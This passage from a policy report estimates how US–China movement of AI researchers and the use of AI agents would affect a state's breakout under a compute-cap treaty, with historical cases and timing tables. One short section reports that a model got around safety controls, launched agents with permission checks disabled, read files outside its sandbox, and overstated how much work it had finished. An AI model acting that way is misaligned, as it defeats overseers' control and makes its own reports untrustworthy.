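| Exit rules (China) | Citizens suspected of certain offences | Case by case | Researchers abroad are afraid to return |
| Travel approvals (China, unnamed sources) | Leading AI and chip staff, and some relatives | Probably as soon as officials notify them | Engineers leave early in their careers |

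The deemed-export order is the only American tool here that can take people off a project within hours. But it cannot keep them in the country, so a Chinese researcher barred from work is free to take a job in Shenzhen. China can use its exit controls to stop a researcher in Beijing from leaving, but those controls don't affect a Chinese citizen in San Francisco who decides never to visit China.

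The June order could easily have driven some researchers away. Fortune (2026) reported that Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted it would convince many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to go back to China. Earlier pressure had a smaller effect, since most of the researchers Sheehan and Zhuang followed stayed through five years of Proclamation 10043. But those restrictions mostly affected other people's visas, whereas the June order locked researchers out of models they had helped to build. A single 18-day episode may not change many careers, but researchers would find a second one harder to dismiss as a misunderstanding.

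China's controls may deter the people it most wants to bring home. A Google researcher weighing an offer from ByteDance now has to consider that accepting it could mean asking permission to visit friends in California. Bloomberg also expected some engineers to have to decide early in their careers whether to work on sensitive technology in China or go abroad while they still could.

If the approvals put off half of the six or so people a year who might otherwise leave five labs like OpenAI for China, China would lose roughly three experienced recruits a year. The seven Chinese labs counted earlier have about 160 senior people, so the approvals would offset that loss if they kept about three of those people, or 2 percent, from leaving each year.

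They could plausibly do that, so in the short run China may end up with more experienced people than it otherwise would. But a team trying to go beyond the frontier could still be worse off, because it would lack the recruits' recent knowledge of American labs.

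## How far AI agents can replace missing engineers

AI agents can now do much of the engineering in a training run, but they still need experienced people to direct them and check their work. Agents would therefore help a state that is short of engineers more than one that has lost its senior researchers. How much they help also depends on which models the state can use, because the strongest are American and their owners can refuse service.

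### Kernels and moving code between chips

Writing kernels suits agents because a computer can test the result. The agent starts with a slow but correct version of an operation, writes a faster one and checks that the two give the same answers. It then times the new kernel and tries again. According to *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026), earlier systems often wrote a kernel in a single attempt, while agents improve it over many rounds. Some agents keep many versions and build on the best ones.

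Agents have had more trouble writing kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips than for GPUs. In January, *AscendCraft* (2026) gave two reasons. Models have had far fewer public Ascend kernels to learn from, and AscendC makes the programmer manage memory and data movement explicitly, which makes mistakes more likely. By October, researchers had published at least five systems that write Ascend kernels with AI, including *CANNBot-CAKE* (2026), which uses several agents.

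A kernel ten times faster than a poor one may still leave most of the chip's capacity unused, so a large speedup on a benchmark can be misleading. *CANN Bench* (2026) therefore compares agents' kernels with the limits of Huawei's hardware. *KernelGenBench* (2026) tests agents' kernels on chips from several manufacturers. *D2K-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can turn an expert's design into an efficient kernel, which is the closest of the three to how a breakout team might work.

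Agents also help migrate large programs. Agents and developers working together finished one complex migration at Google six times faster than they would have a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model helped the company's engineers complete migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

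Moving a training run to a different chip is riskier, because a mistake may show up only as slightly wrong numbers. Still, an agent could do much of the checking that China Telecom and Huawei did by hand, since each comparison between the old and new chips gives a measurable result. An engineer would have to decide how large a mismatch to accept.

### Experiments, faults and research direction

Agents are very good at experiments with a clear score. Anthropic's Mythos 5 made a small model train almost 70 times faster in one test, according to Data Science Dojo, a company that teaches data science. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the safety report released with the model in September, states that recent models have beaten the highest human scores on many of the company's automated AI research tasks, and Anthropic no longer gives those tasks much weight.

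METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, tried Mythos 5.1 on a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than two earlier Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5. METR thought Anthropic might have trained the models on similar tasks, in which case the result would overstate their general ability.

Finding the cause of a fault is harder. Anthropic tests this with CoBench, which uses problems its engineers have already solved. The model gets the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents as they stood at the time, and must work out what went wrong. A second model compares its answer with the cause the engineers found. Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85 percent. Mythos 5.1 fell short and scored slightly lower than Opus 5, although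 staff found it somewhat more useful in practice.

CoBench is the public test closest to monitoring a training run, but it covers only diagnosis. The person on call also has to decide whether to stop thousands of chips while the cause is uncertain.

Choosing what to investigate is the agents' weakest area. METR gave Mythos 5.1 an open-ended research task ending in a written report and a set of conceptual arguments to assess, and the model performed below expert level on both. METR concluded that the model is strongest where feedback is objective and plentiful, and suspected that much AI research offers too little such feedback for the model's skills to automate the work. People also learn slowly where such feedback is scarce.

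These results will soon be out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are getting better at AI research and harder to measure.

### More code, and how much more progress

AI writes over 90 percent of Anthropic's code, according to The Decoder, and 75 percent of new code at Google, up from 25 percent in October 2024. Human developers review the AI-written code at Google. The pseudonymous OpenAI researcher "roon" said in January 2026 that he no longer wrote any code himself, Fortune (2026) reported. Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, had submitted 49 code changes in two days, all written by Claude.

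A developer can submit many more changes without finishing much more useful work. Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before they had coding agents, but the company considers that figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The median estimate in its March survey of 130 employees was a fourfold increase in output. Anthropic thinks the true figure is a bit lower, because METR has found that developers tend to overestimate what they gain from AI. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

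The best independent evidence is on how fast Anthropic's models are improving. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

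The amount of code rose eightfold, while output rose perhaps fourfold and progress about doubled. These figures cover different periods and can't be compared exactly, but they show why the share of code written by AI is a poor guide to how many people a project can do without.

Even the doubling is uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Benchmarks also consist mostly of well-defined tasks, which agents do best. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure.

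Anthropic read the trend differently in September. It saw no sustained doubling due to AI and described its recent gains as a single jump that came with the model Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, accepts that this reading fits the released models, but argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that it does not fit once unreleased models are included.

According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version of Anthropic's August report said the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2", but the confidential version called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the confidential version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

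### The people a team would still need

Human engineers still have to make the decisions where a mistake would do the most damage. Anthropic found in September that Mythos 5.1 was not close to replacing its researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. The model often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how much of a job it had finished, and repeated actions that were not working. One such mistake during a large training run on a small hidden cluster could waste two months.

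People also have to replace broken servers, reconnect cables and deal with suppliers, and a covert project has to bring them into the secret.

A government will also want a person to answer for what the agents do. In fewer than one in 10,000 of the responses that Anthropic monitored, Mythos 5.1 got around safety controls or launched other agents with their permission checks turned off. An outside tester saw it use a software flaw to read files outside its assigned environment. Anthropic rated that incident low in severity, but an agent that accessed the internet without permission could expose a covert project. The team would need someone able to restrict and monitor its agents.

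Agents might reduce the headcount of the middle-case team of 93. Suppose each person who isn't senior can do the work of four with agents' help, in line with the staff survey. On the main run the factor is only two, because people have to cover every shift. The number of senior people stays the same.

| Job | Without agents (senior) | With agents (senior) |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | 26 (2) | 8 (2) |
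| Small experiments, design and settings | 14 (3) | 6 (3) |
| Main run and infrastructure | 22 (4) | 13 (4) |
| Post-training | 22 (2) | 7 (2) |
| Evaluation | 9 (1) | 3 (1) |
| **Total** | **93 (12)** | **37 (12)** |

On the same assumptions, the low-case team would shrink from 31 people to about 14, still including six senior people. Fourteen people are much easier to hide than 31, so agents may help a covert project most by reducing the number of people who know about it.

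Agents would not increase the number of teams that either country could staff. In the earlier estimate, a large lab has 31 senior people, enough for two middle-case teams with or without agents, so each country could still staff 11 teams. That number would rise if agents let one senior person cover several jobs. There are signs of this at Anthropic, where a survey of 132 engineers and researchers found that staff were becoming more "full-stack", or able to work outside their own specialism.

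During a long treaty, agents could make the shortage of senior people worse, because engineers gain tacit knowledge by doing the junior work that agents are taking over. A government that wanted to break out after ten years under a cap might have excellent agents but few people who had learned to supervise a large training run.

### The case that talent is ceasing to matter

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who did not work on its assessment, thinks that outsiders underestimate what a doubling of progress means. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works back from it in four steps:

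1. Models improve through more training compute and better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must be improving two to three times as fast to double progress overall.
2. Finding better methods takes computing power for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour must have become four to nine times as productive.
3. Researchers use up the easier ideas first, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour every month. That puts today's gain at perhaps ten times.
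4. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which roughly agrees.

Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speedup by hiring more people, however many it hired. If that is right, access to a strong model would be more valuable in a breakout than a large staff. If a lab lost half its researchers and the rest worked ten times as fast, it would have five times its original labour.

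Mowshowitz writes that a simple extrapolation suggests AI will be improving itself without people within a year, with no clear bottleneck to stop it. If that happens, the size of either country's talent pool might hardly matter.

The tenfold figure depends heavily on its starting measurement. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4, the first two steps imply that labour has become only about three times as productive. The staff reports are a kind of evidence that METR distrusts, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

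Even if the figure is right, it applies to a lab full of experienced people. A faster researcher reaches the next decision sooner, but a team gains much less if nobody on it can make that decision. Cotra's argument therefore better supports the claim that a state can break out with a small team than the claim that it can do so with an inexperienced one.

### The case that experiments become the limit

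Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the speedup came from AI. When researchers work faster, they have more ideas to test, so a lab has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Using a formula that combines labour and computing power, Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once these extra chips are counted. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speedup, but that conclusion does not cover chips used for experiments.

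Tadepalli concludes that regulators should limit the computing power available for research. Such a limit could slow a breakout. Agents could write the code for the earlier example's 30 pilot runs in a day or two, but running them one after another on 10,000 H100s would still take 87 days. On a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, they would take almost two and a half years.

Better judgement could reduce the number of pilot experiments needed, but agents are weakest at choosing what to test. Agents also need chips to run. Peter Wildeford, an AI forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies use about 10,000 times more computing power to run their models than outsiders do. A covert team that copied this approach would have to divert chips from training.

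The two cases apply to different kinds of breakout. A team that repeats a known recipe needs few new experiments, so agents can do much of its work and it doesn't wait long for chips. A team that goes beyond the frontier needs many experiments and good judgement about them. Agents would help by writing the code, but the team would still have to wait for chips and rely on a few experienced people.

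### Who could use the best models

A cap on training would probably leave existing models in use, as the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues does. It would also preserve the American lead, because China could not legally train a larger model to catch up. American labs also keep some models private. Anthropic's August risk report described two that the company has no plans to release.

The best downloadable models are Chinese and some months behind the best models overall. If the gap is about eight months, a Chinese team in December 2026 will have models roughly as good as those Anthropic's engineers had that spring, when they estimated a fourfold gain. That gain would be enough for the 37-person team in the table. American teams can download the same models, so these models give China no advantage.

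China needs this help more, at least for engineering, because agents can do some of the work on Ascend chips that would otherwise fall to a few experienced Huawei engineers. Agents may therefore relieve more of China's shortage in an open breakout that repeats a known training recipe. The United States would benefit more in work beyond the frontier, since it has stronger models and more people who know what to ask of them.

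Access to another company's model is easy to lose. The June 2026 order shut off two of Anthropic's models within hours. A company can also refuse particular kinds of work. According to Data Science Dojo, Fable 5 at its release passed requests about developing frontier language models to a weaker model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 mentions safeguards for such requests. The announcements of versions 5.1 and 5.2 name only biology and cybersecurity, so Anthropic may have relaxed this rule.

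A covert team could probably use an outside model for small, ordinary tasks, such as writing a data filter. For harder problems it would have to share much more. On CoBench, a model needs the code, logs and internal messages to find a fault, and anyone who saw the same material from a secret project could tell that the project was training a large model. A Chinese team would be giving that evidence to an American company. An American team could tell the company about the project, but then more people would know about it.

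The safer choice is to download a model and run it on the project's own machines. The engineers who moved DeepSeek-V4-Flash to AMD hardware served 64 requests at once on four accelerators, so a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could keep dozens of agents working with less than 1 percent of its capacity. But V4-Flash is the smaller of DeepSeek's V4 models, and a team that relied on it would need more help from its senior people than one with access to Fable 5.2.

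## How a treaty crisis could move researchers between the countries

Even with AI agents, a breakout team needs a core of experienced people, and a crisis over a compute cap could change which country they work in. Who moves, and how fast, would depend on the kind of crisis. No such cap has ever existed, so the best evidence comes from earlier cases in which governments dismissed, detained or competed for scientists.

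### A cap takes effect and researchers lose their work

Many people at AI labs would keep their jobs under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, since existing models would keep running and work on particular uses would continue. The people who design and train new general-purpose models would lose most of their work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff worldwide, based on the contributor lists of six companies and an allowance for companies that don't publish such lists.

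If the cap binds both countries, frontier AI researchers would have little professional reason to move from one to the other, because neither would allow frontier work. US visa rules would still force some to move. An H-1B holder who loses a job generally has 60 days to find another employer, change status or leave the United States. A Chinese engineer on an H-1B whose training team closes in January might therefore have to return to China by the end of March. Citizens and green-card holders have no such deadline. Leading AI staff in China who need approval to travel could leave only if officials let them.

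Soviet weapons scientists lost their work in a similar way after 1991. Between 30,000 and 75,000 senior scientists worked at several hundred institutes when the Soviet Union collapsed, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Western governments feared that some would sell their skills to Iran, Iraq or North Korea. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, which paid these scientists to do civilian research. A sister centre in Kyiv did the same. Senior scientists received $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average Russian wage was about $4. According to the National Academies' *International Science and Technology Center*, the ISTC supported about 74,000 people for more than $860 million, which works out to roughly $12,000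 each.

The centres reached many people but took up little of their time. In 2000, about 6,500 senior scientists worked on American-funded projects, between 9 and 22 percent of the estimated total. Three-quarters of them spent four and a half months or less on this work, and GAO found that auditors had no right to check what they did for the rest of the year. According to the National Academies, GAO had warned in 1995 that most of the scientists still worked for institutes engaged in weapons research. The Russian government also controlled which proposals went forward, and four military biology institutes never submitted any.

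It is hard to know how many scientists would have left without the payments. About 300 from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. Nobody knows how many went to countries suspected of seeking such weapons, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. One former institute director offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992 and reportedly got no answer.

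The best evidence that the payments helped is a survey of Russian scientists by Ball and Gerber, in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*. About a fifth of the scientists said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, and those with Western grants were less willing than those without. However, survey answers don't always predict what people do, and scientists who sought Western grants may have been less willing to begin with.

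Idle AI researchers would be much better off than Soviet physicists were in 1992, because banks, drug companies and ordinary software firms would compete to hire them. Few would leave the country because they needed money, but some might leave to keep working at the frontier, and a grant for other work would do little to stop them.

The ISTC agreement took effect in March 1994, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*, more than two years after the Soviet collapse. If a treaty body took that long to offer idle AI researchers work, most of them would already have found something else to do. Governments would know a treaty was coming, though, so they would have time to prepare.

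### One side suspects the other of cheating

Under the draft treaty, a government accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Individual researchers could come under suspicion sooner. American officials could bar Chinese nationals from a lab's models within hours, as the June 2026 order showed, and Chinese officials could stop approving travel.

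Both steps would give people reasons to move between the countries, though neither would move anyone at once. Chinese researchers whom an American lab had barred might look for work in China. A researcher in China who had seen evidence of cheating might want to escape. The draft would oblige governments to offer such whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe passage. American law has long provided for similar cases, and an act of 1949 allowed up to 100 defectors a year to enter with their immediate families. But a whistleblower in Beijing would first have to get out of China, and might have to leave relatives behind.

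The American government lost one of its leading rocket engineers through suspicion of this kind. Qian Xuesen, who was born in Shanghai, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1945 the US Army gave him the rank of colonel and sent him to Germany to question rocket scientists. On June 6, 1950, it revoked his security clearance over alleged communist sympathies, which officials never proved. Two weeks later he announced that he would resign from Caltech.

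Qian planned to go to China to settle family matters and then come back. Before he could leave, customs officials seized papers he was shipping, though investigators later found nothing classified among them. The immigration service detained him for two weeks that September, then kept him under surveillance and partial house arrest for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. In 1955 the American government let him go in exchange for pilots captured in the Korean War. He went on to lead China's missile and space programmes.

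Qian's case is a poor guide to how much one person could add to Chinese AI. China had very little expertise in rockets in 1955, so a single expert could shape the whole field, whereas several Chinese labs already know how to train large models. AI knowledge also goes out of date faster, so a researcher's knowledge of training methods would be of little use after five years away from a lab. But China also gained Qian's ability to choose problems and build an organisation, which he did not lose during his years of house arrest.

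Qian's case is a useful guide to how people decide to leave. He had meant to return to America after visiting China, but losing his clearance helped make the move permanent. Researchers told Metz and Tan that they feared being refused re-entry. In a crisis, that fear could force a researcher with a sick parent in Shanghai either to give up visiting or to leave the United States for good.

### One side withdraws

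If one country withdrew from the treaty, it would be the only one of the two where idle researchers could do frontier work, which would give them a reason to work there. The draft treaty requires twelve months' notice, so that country's recruiters would also have up to a year to make offers before the withdrawal took effect.

If China withdrew from the treaty, it would probably approach Chinese-origin researchers in the United States first. They could usually work in Chinese, and many would have former classmates at the labs that were hiring. China has also spent the past two years trying to attract scientists of other nationalities, with a new visa and large research grants, according to The Straits Times.

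The United States could forbid its citizens and green-card holders to work on the Chinese project. It did something similar in 2022, when it barred them from helping some Chinese chip factories without a licence. Such a rule would not apply to a Chinese citizen who gave up an H-1B job and flew home. Scher and colleagues list visa bans among the penalties for governments that refuse to cooperate, but a ban on Chinese researchers could push them towards the Chinese project. Someone without a family or a house to sell could leave within days, though most people would probably need weeks or months.

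If the United States withdrew from the treaty, its labs could rehire their former staff, most of whom would still live nearby. The Chinese-origin researchers among them would not need to move. Researchers in China would have trouble leaving, so most new recruits would come from countries such as Britain and Canada.

A government may also recruit people simply to keep them away from a rival. At the end of the Second World War, American and British teams captured German nuclear scientists partly to keep them from the Soviet Union. The United States also hired German rocket engineers through Operation Paperclip. Those teams could work freely in Germany because Allied armies occupied it. In a treaty crisis, the United States and China could not capture each other's researchers that way, so each would have to make them a better offer.

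### Both sides mobilise

If both countries raced to train beyond the cap, each would try within days to stop its own researchers from leaving. China could refuse all travel requests from AI staff, and the United States could also bar Chinese nationals from its labs. Most of the movement would therefore happen before mobilisation, while people could still get flights and job offers. Afterwards, many would be stuck where they were. If a researcher in California could neither enter the lab nor fly to Beijing, the American team would lose that person without the Chinese team gaining them.

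The United States would have to decide about far more researchers from the other country than China would. The Carnegie Endowment sample has nearly 1,500 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States and about 50 American-origin researchers in China, a ratio of 30 to one.

In 1933, Germany excluded scientists by origin on a large scale. A law of April 7 forced out more than 1,300 academics by the end of the year because they were Jewish, "non-Aryan" or politically suspect, according to the Center for Jewish History's *Between Antisemitism and Activism*. Within two years, Germany had dismissed about 18 percent of its mathematics professors, Times Higher Education reported. The historian Ute Deichmann found that 25 percent of chemists and 13 percent of biologists emigrated or lost their posts. For physicists, the data suggest between 16 and 25 percent, according to the Minnesota Daily. Deichmann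 also found that the emigrants had been more successful, as a group, than those who stayed.

The German government dismissed scholars within months, but they took much longer to find new posts. Exiles founded an association in 1933 to help them, and in 1936 it was still circulating a list of scholars who needed work. Physics Today's *The scientific exodus from Nazi Germany* follows the movements of 129 physicists on that list.

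Chinese AI researchers would probably be less likely to leave the United States than Jewish scholars were to leave Germany. German Jews faced persecution that went far beyond their jobs, while a Chinese researcher barred from OpenAI could teach, join a bank or wait for the crisis to pass. But the German scholars scattered across many countries, and some struggled to find any post. A larger share of the Chinese researchers who left would end up in one rival country, because China would be the obvious destination and has rich employers eager to hire them.

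### How far the totals would shift

Carnegie's sample of 10,280 authors can show how much a wave of departures would change each country's pool of researchers. Based on the shares The Information reports, about 3,516 of them are in the United States and about 4,174 are in China.

Nikkei Asia reports that people of Chinese origin made up 38 percent of the American group in 2022. Carnegie found that their share had since risen by 4 percentage points, which makes it 42 percent, or about 1,480 people.

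| Share of the 1,480 who move to China | People who move | American pool | Chinese pool | Researchers in China for each one in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3,516 | 4,174 | 1.19 |
| 10% | 148 | 3,368 (down 4%) | 4,322 (up 3.5%) | 1.28 |
| 50% | 740 | 2,776 (down 21%) | 4,914 (up 18%) | 1.77 |

The 42 percent may be a little high, because The Economist's own sample for the same conference gave about 35 percent. At 35 percent, the American pool would shrink by 3.5 percent in the first case and 17.5 percent in the second. The sample covers only 40 percent of the conference's authors, so if the rest are similar, about two and a half times as many people would move.

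The loss in the 10 percent case is about the same as one that occurred over six years without a crisis, when ten of the 100 researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed went back to China. In a crisis, the same loss would happen within a few months. In the 50 percent case, the United States would lose about the same share of its researchers as Germany lost of its physicists. Germany had led the world in science before 1933 and never regained that position. The war also did much of the damage, so the German case can't show what a loss of that size would do by itself.

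Some researchers would leave American labs without going to China. If 740 lost their access and stayed in California, the American pool would still shrink by 21 percent, but the Chinese pool would not grow. Barring researchers could therefore harm the United States as much as losing them to China, though China's gain depends on how many arrive.

### Why a few people can matter more than the shares

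The table counts every author equally, but very few of them could lead a frontier training run. Asked in 2025 how many people he would trust with a huge amount of computing power to develop a frontier model, David Luan, then the head of an AI research lab at Amazon, said "sub-150", according to Scher and colleagues. That is close to the stricter of the earlier estimates, which was 106 senior people across the two countries.

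On that stricter estimate, a large lab has about ten senior people among its 270 researchers and engineers. If four of them left together, the lab would lose 1.5 percent of its staff and 40 percent of the people who have made the main decisions on a large run.

Studies of the German dismissals support part of this argument. In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger (2009) used records of all physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938 to study those who stayed. Scientists who lost colleagues in their own department were about as productive as before, but those who lost a co-author became less productive. According to Times Higher Education, his separate study of mathematics found that doctoral students suffered most when they lost a highly cited supervisor.

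Whether a scientist had worked closely with the people who left therefore mattered more than how many left. An AI training team is more like a group of co-authors than a university department, because everyone on it depends on the same few decisions about one model. But an AI lab that loses a leader can promote the deputy who watched those decisions being made, whereas a mathematician's student in 1933 could not easily find another supervisor of the same standing.

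China would gain less from the four researchers than the American lab lost. They would arrive without their code, might not know their new colleagues, and might have to work with Ascend chips they had never used. They would mainly help a project going beyond the frontier, and mostly in the first year.

### Remedies and the objections to them

One remedy is to pay idle researchers for civilian or safety work, as the ISTC did. Scher and colleagues cite the centre as a model for keeping experts away from banned research. At $500,000 each, the 5,000 technical staff would cost $2.5 billion a year. This is about eleven times what Congress had appropriated for the Moscow and Kyiv centres by 2001, but the two governments could afford it.

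The main objection to safety research is that it could keep a breakout team in practice. Safety researchers often train models themselves, so a government that kept 200 of them together in one institute could put them on a secret training run at short notice. Medical or scientific work would let their skill at training models fade, but it would appeal less to the people most likely to leave.

Paying people to stay also does not stop them from teaching. Foreign students could learn weapons skills at Russian institutes without any Russian scientist emigrating, which Parrish and Robinson (2000) called "brain drain through training". In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg for this reason. The draft would forbid teaching banned AI methods, but a government would have trouble policing conversations between former colleagues.

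A second remedy is guaranteed residence, which would remove the 60-day deadline for people who lost their jobs. The Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992 offered up to 750 visas to experts in weapons and other advanced technology. A programme of that size would probably be large enough to cover the frontier labs' staff with Chinese degrees. If five labs each had as many of these staff as OpenAI credited on GPT-5, there would be about 360 in total, some of them already citizens.

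Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, argues for keeping Chinese researchers because the United States would need major new investment to replace them, and because restrictions speed up China's efforts to do without American training. Damien Ma, who led the Carnegie study, has called for the president to revoke the 2020 proclamation against some Chinese graduate students, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026).

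Security officials would object that the export rules on foreign persons do not apply to permanent residents, so a spy could benefit as easily as anyone else. Simon proposes keeping tight controls on the most sensitive work and leaving the rest open. That would work better at a lab that already limits access to its model weights than at one where hundreds of engineers can copy them. The Chinese government might also see the offer as an attempt to poach its citizens, with the treaty as a pretext. A green card also would not help a researcher who wanted to leave mainly because of family in China.

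The offer would do the most good if it were made before a crisis, ideally when the cap was signed. If officials waited until a crisis, many of the people they wanted would accept other jobs before their applications were processed.

The two governments could also agree on recruitment rules, such as not hiring each other's frontier researchers for a fixed period or reporting when one moves to another country. The draft already suggests monitoring the jobs and whereabouts of people who used to do restricted research, which is feasible if only a few hundred of them matter.

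These rules would burden people who had done nothing wrong. A researcher who moves to Hangzhou to care for a parent looks much like one recruited by a breakout project, and a ban on hiring would stop both. A government that had decided to break the cap would ignore the ban. Requiring only a report of each move would be fairer, and the other country would still learn that an important researcher had left.

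Even a reporting rule needs a list of names, and the list could be misused. A 1936 list of exiled German scholars helped them find work abroad, but from a list of the few hundred people who can lead a frontier training run, each government would learn whom to recruit and whom to stop from leaving.

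## Estimating the delay that a shortage of people would cause

A shortage of people delays a breakout only if the project would otherwise have finished sooner. For a state that repeats a known recipe, breakout time has four parts:

Breakout time = the longer of (time to gather chips, time to gather a team) + software preparation + training run + time lost to restarts

The state can gather chips and people at the same time, so the delay depends on whichever takes longer. If the chips take four months and the team takes two, hiring everyone in one month would not finish the model sooner. If the team takes six months, faster hiring could save up to two months. A team that arrives early can clean data and test code on a few chips while it waits, which shortens the software preparation.

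People affect every term except the time to gather chips. Experienced engineers prepare the software faster, shorten the run by raising utilisation, and make fewer mistakes that force a restart. In the cases below, the run time includes the short stops after hardware failures, and the restart term covers only training that the team discards.

### Four cases for a known recipe

Every assumption in these cases is illustrative. Some come from earlier examples in this report, and others are guesses.

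- **Open attempts.** A team of 93 trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 10,000 chips.
- **Covert attempts.** A team of 31, including six senior people, just passes the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP proposed by Scher and colleagues, on 1,000 hidden chips.
- **Chips.** Clearing a declared data centre takes half a month, and building a new one takes four. Hiding 1,000 chips with their power and cooling takes two to six months.
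- **Utilisation.** The American teams use chips they know and reach 40 percent in the low case and 20 percent in the high case. The Chinese teams use Chinese chips with the same peak speed and reach 30 and 15 percent.
- **Software.** An experienced team that knows its chips needs one month, or two in secret. In the high cases, the American team knows its chips but has few experienced engineers, and needs three months, or five in secret. The Chinese team is new to its chips and needs six months with Huawei's help, or nine if secrecy limits that help.
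- **Restarts.** In the high case, the team throws away work equal to a quarter of the run.

| Months | US, open | China, open | US, covert | China, covert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather chips | 0.5–4 | 0.5–4 | 2–6 | 2–6 |
| Gather team | 0.5–3 | 0.5–2 | 3–12 | 2–12 |
| Prepare software | 1–3 | 1–6 | 2–5 | 2–9 |
| Training run | 1.0–2.4 | 1.3–3.2 | 1.0–1.9 | 1.3–2.6 |
| Lost to restarts | 0–0.6 | 0–0.8 | 0–0.5 | 0–0.6 |
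| **Breakout time** | **2.5–10** | **2.8–14** | **6–19** | **5.3–24** |
| High case, but with a skilled team | 6 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| **Delay from a shortage of people** | **4** | **8** | **10** | **15** |

The last two rows separate the effect of people from that of chips by keeping the slow chip delivery of the high case and setting every other term to its low value. A shortage of people then accounts for 4 of the 10 months in the American open case and 15 of the 24 months in the Chinese covert case.

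These are the delays if everything goes badly for a project. In the low cases, a shortage of people causes almost no delay, except in the American covert project, where the team is ready one month after the chips.

### Secrecy and bans on foreign staff

Recruiters for a covert project have to approach senior people one at a time. The time this takes is roughly:

Months to recruit = senior people needed / (approaches per month × share who accept)

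The American low case assumes that recruiters approach four people a month and half accept, so filling the six senior places takes three months. The Chinese low case assumes that three-quarters accept, because the government has more ways to press people into service, so recruitment takes two months. In both high cases, recruiters can risk only two approaches a month and a quarter accept, so recruitment takes a year and 18 people turn the project down. Using AI agents would reduce the size of the rest of the team, but the project would still need to fill the six senior places.

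China's pool is small if the project needs people who have led training on Chinese chips. By the earlier estimate, the four organisations that have reportedly pre-trained large models on such chips have about 67 senior people. Huawei and China Telecom, for which the evidence is strongest, have about 24. In the high case, recruiters limited to those two companies would have to approach all of their senior people.

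Vetting would take time even for a project the government had announced. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers and intelligence professionals, warned that a national project to build superintelligence would be hard to set up and secure.

A ban on foreign staff would affect the United States much more than China. If it removed 30 percent of the researchers and engineers at each American lab, a large lab would still have about 189 people, enough for two teams of 93. If it removed 70 percent, close to the share of leading researchers in the United States who were foreign-born or foreign-educated in 2023, a large lab would have 81 people left, and the government would have to combine staff from at least two labs.

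The high value for the American open case allows three months for this. Those months overlap with the wait for chips, so the ban adds nothing if the chips take four months anyway, but adds two and a half months if they are ready in half a month. The ban could also slow the training run by removing the engineers who tune the software. If utilisation fell from 40 to 20 percent, a 30-day run would take 60 days.

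A covert American project would probably hire only cleared citizens anyway, so a new ban would change its plans less. But if requiring citizenship excluded 70 percent of the 17 or so candidates estimated earlier, about five would remain, one fewer than the project needs.

### Which assumptions matter most

The table below starts from the high cases and changes one term at a time to its low value.

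| Months saved | US, open | China, open | US, covert | China, covert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips arrive sooner | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Team forms sooner | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Software is ready sooner | 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Run goes faster | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

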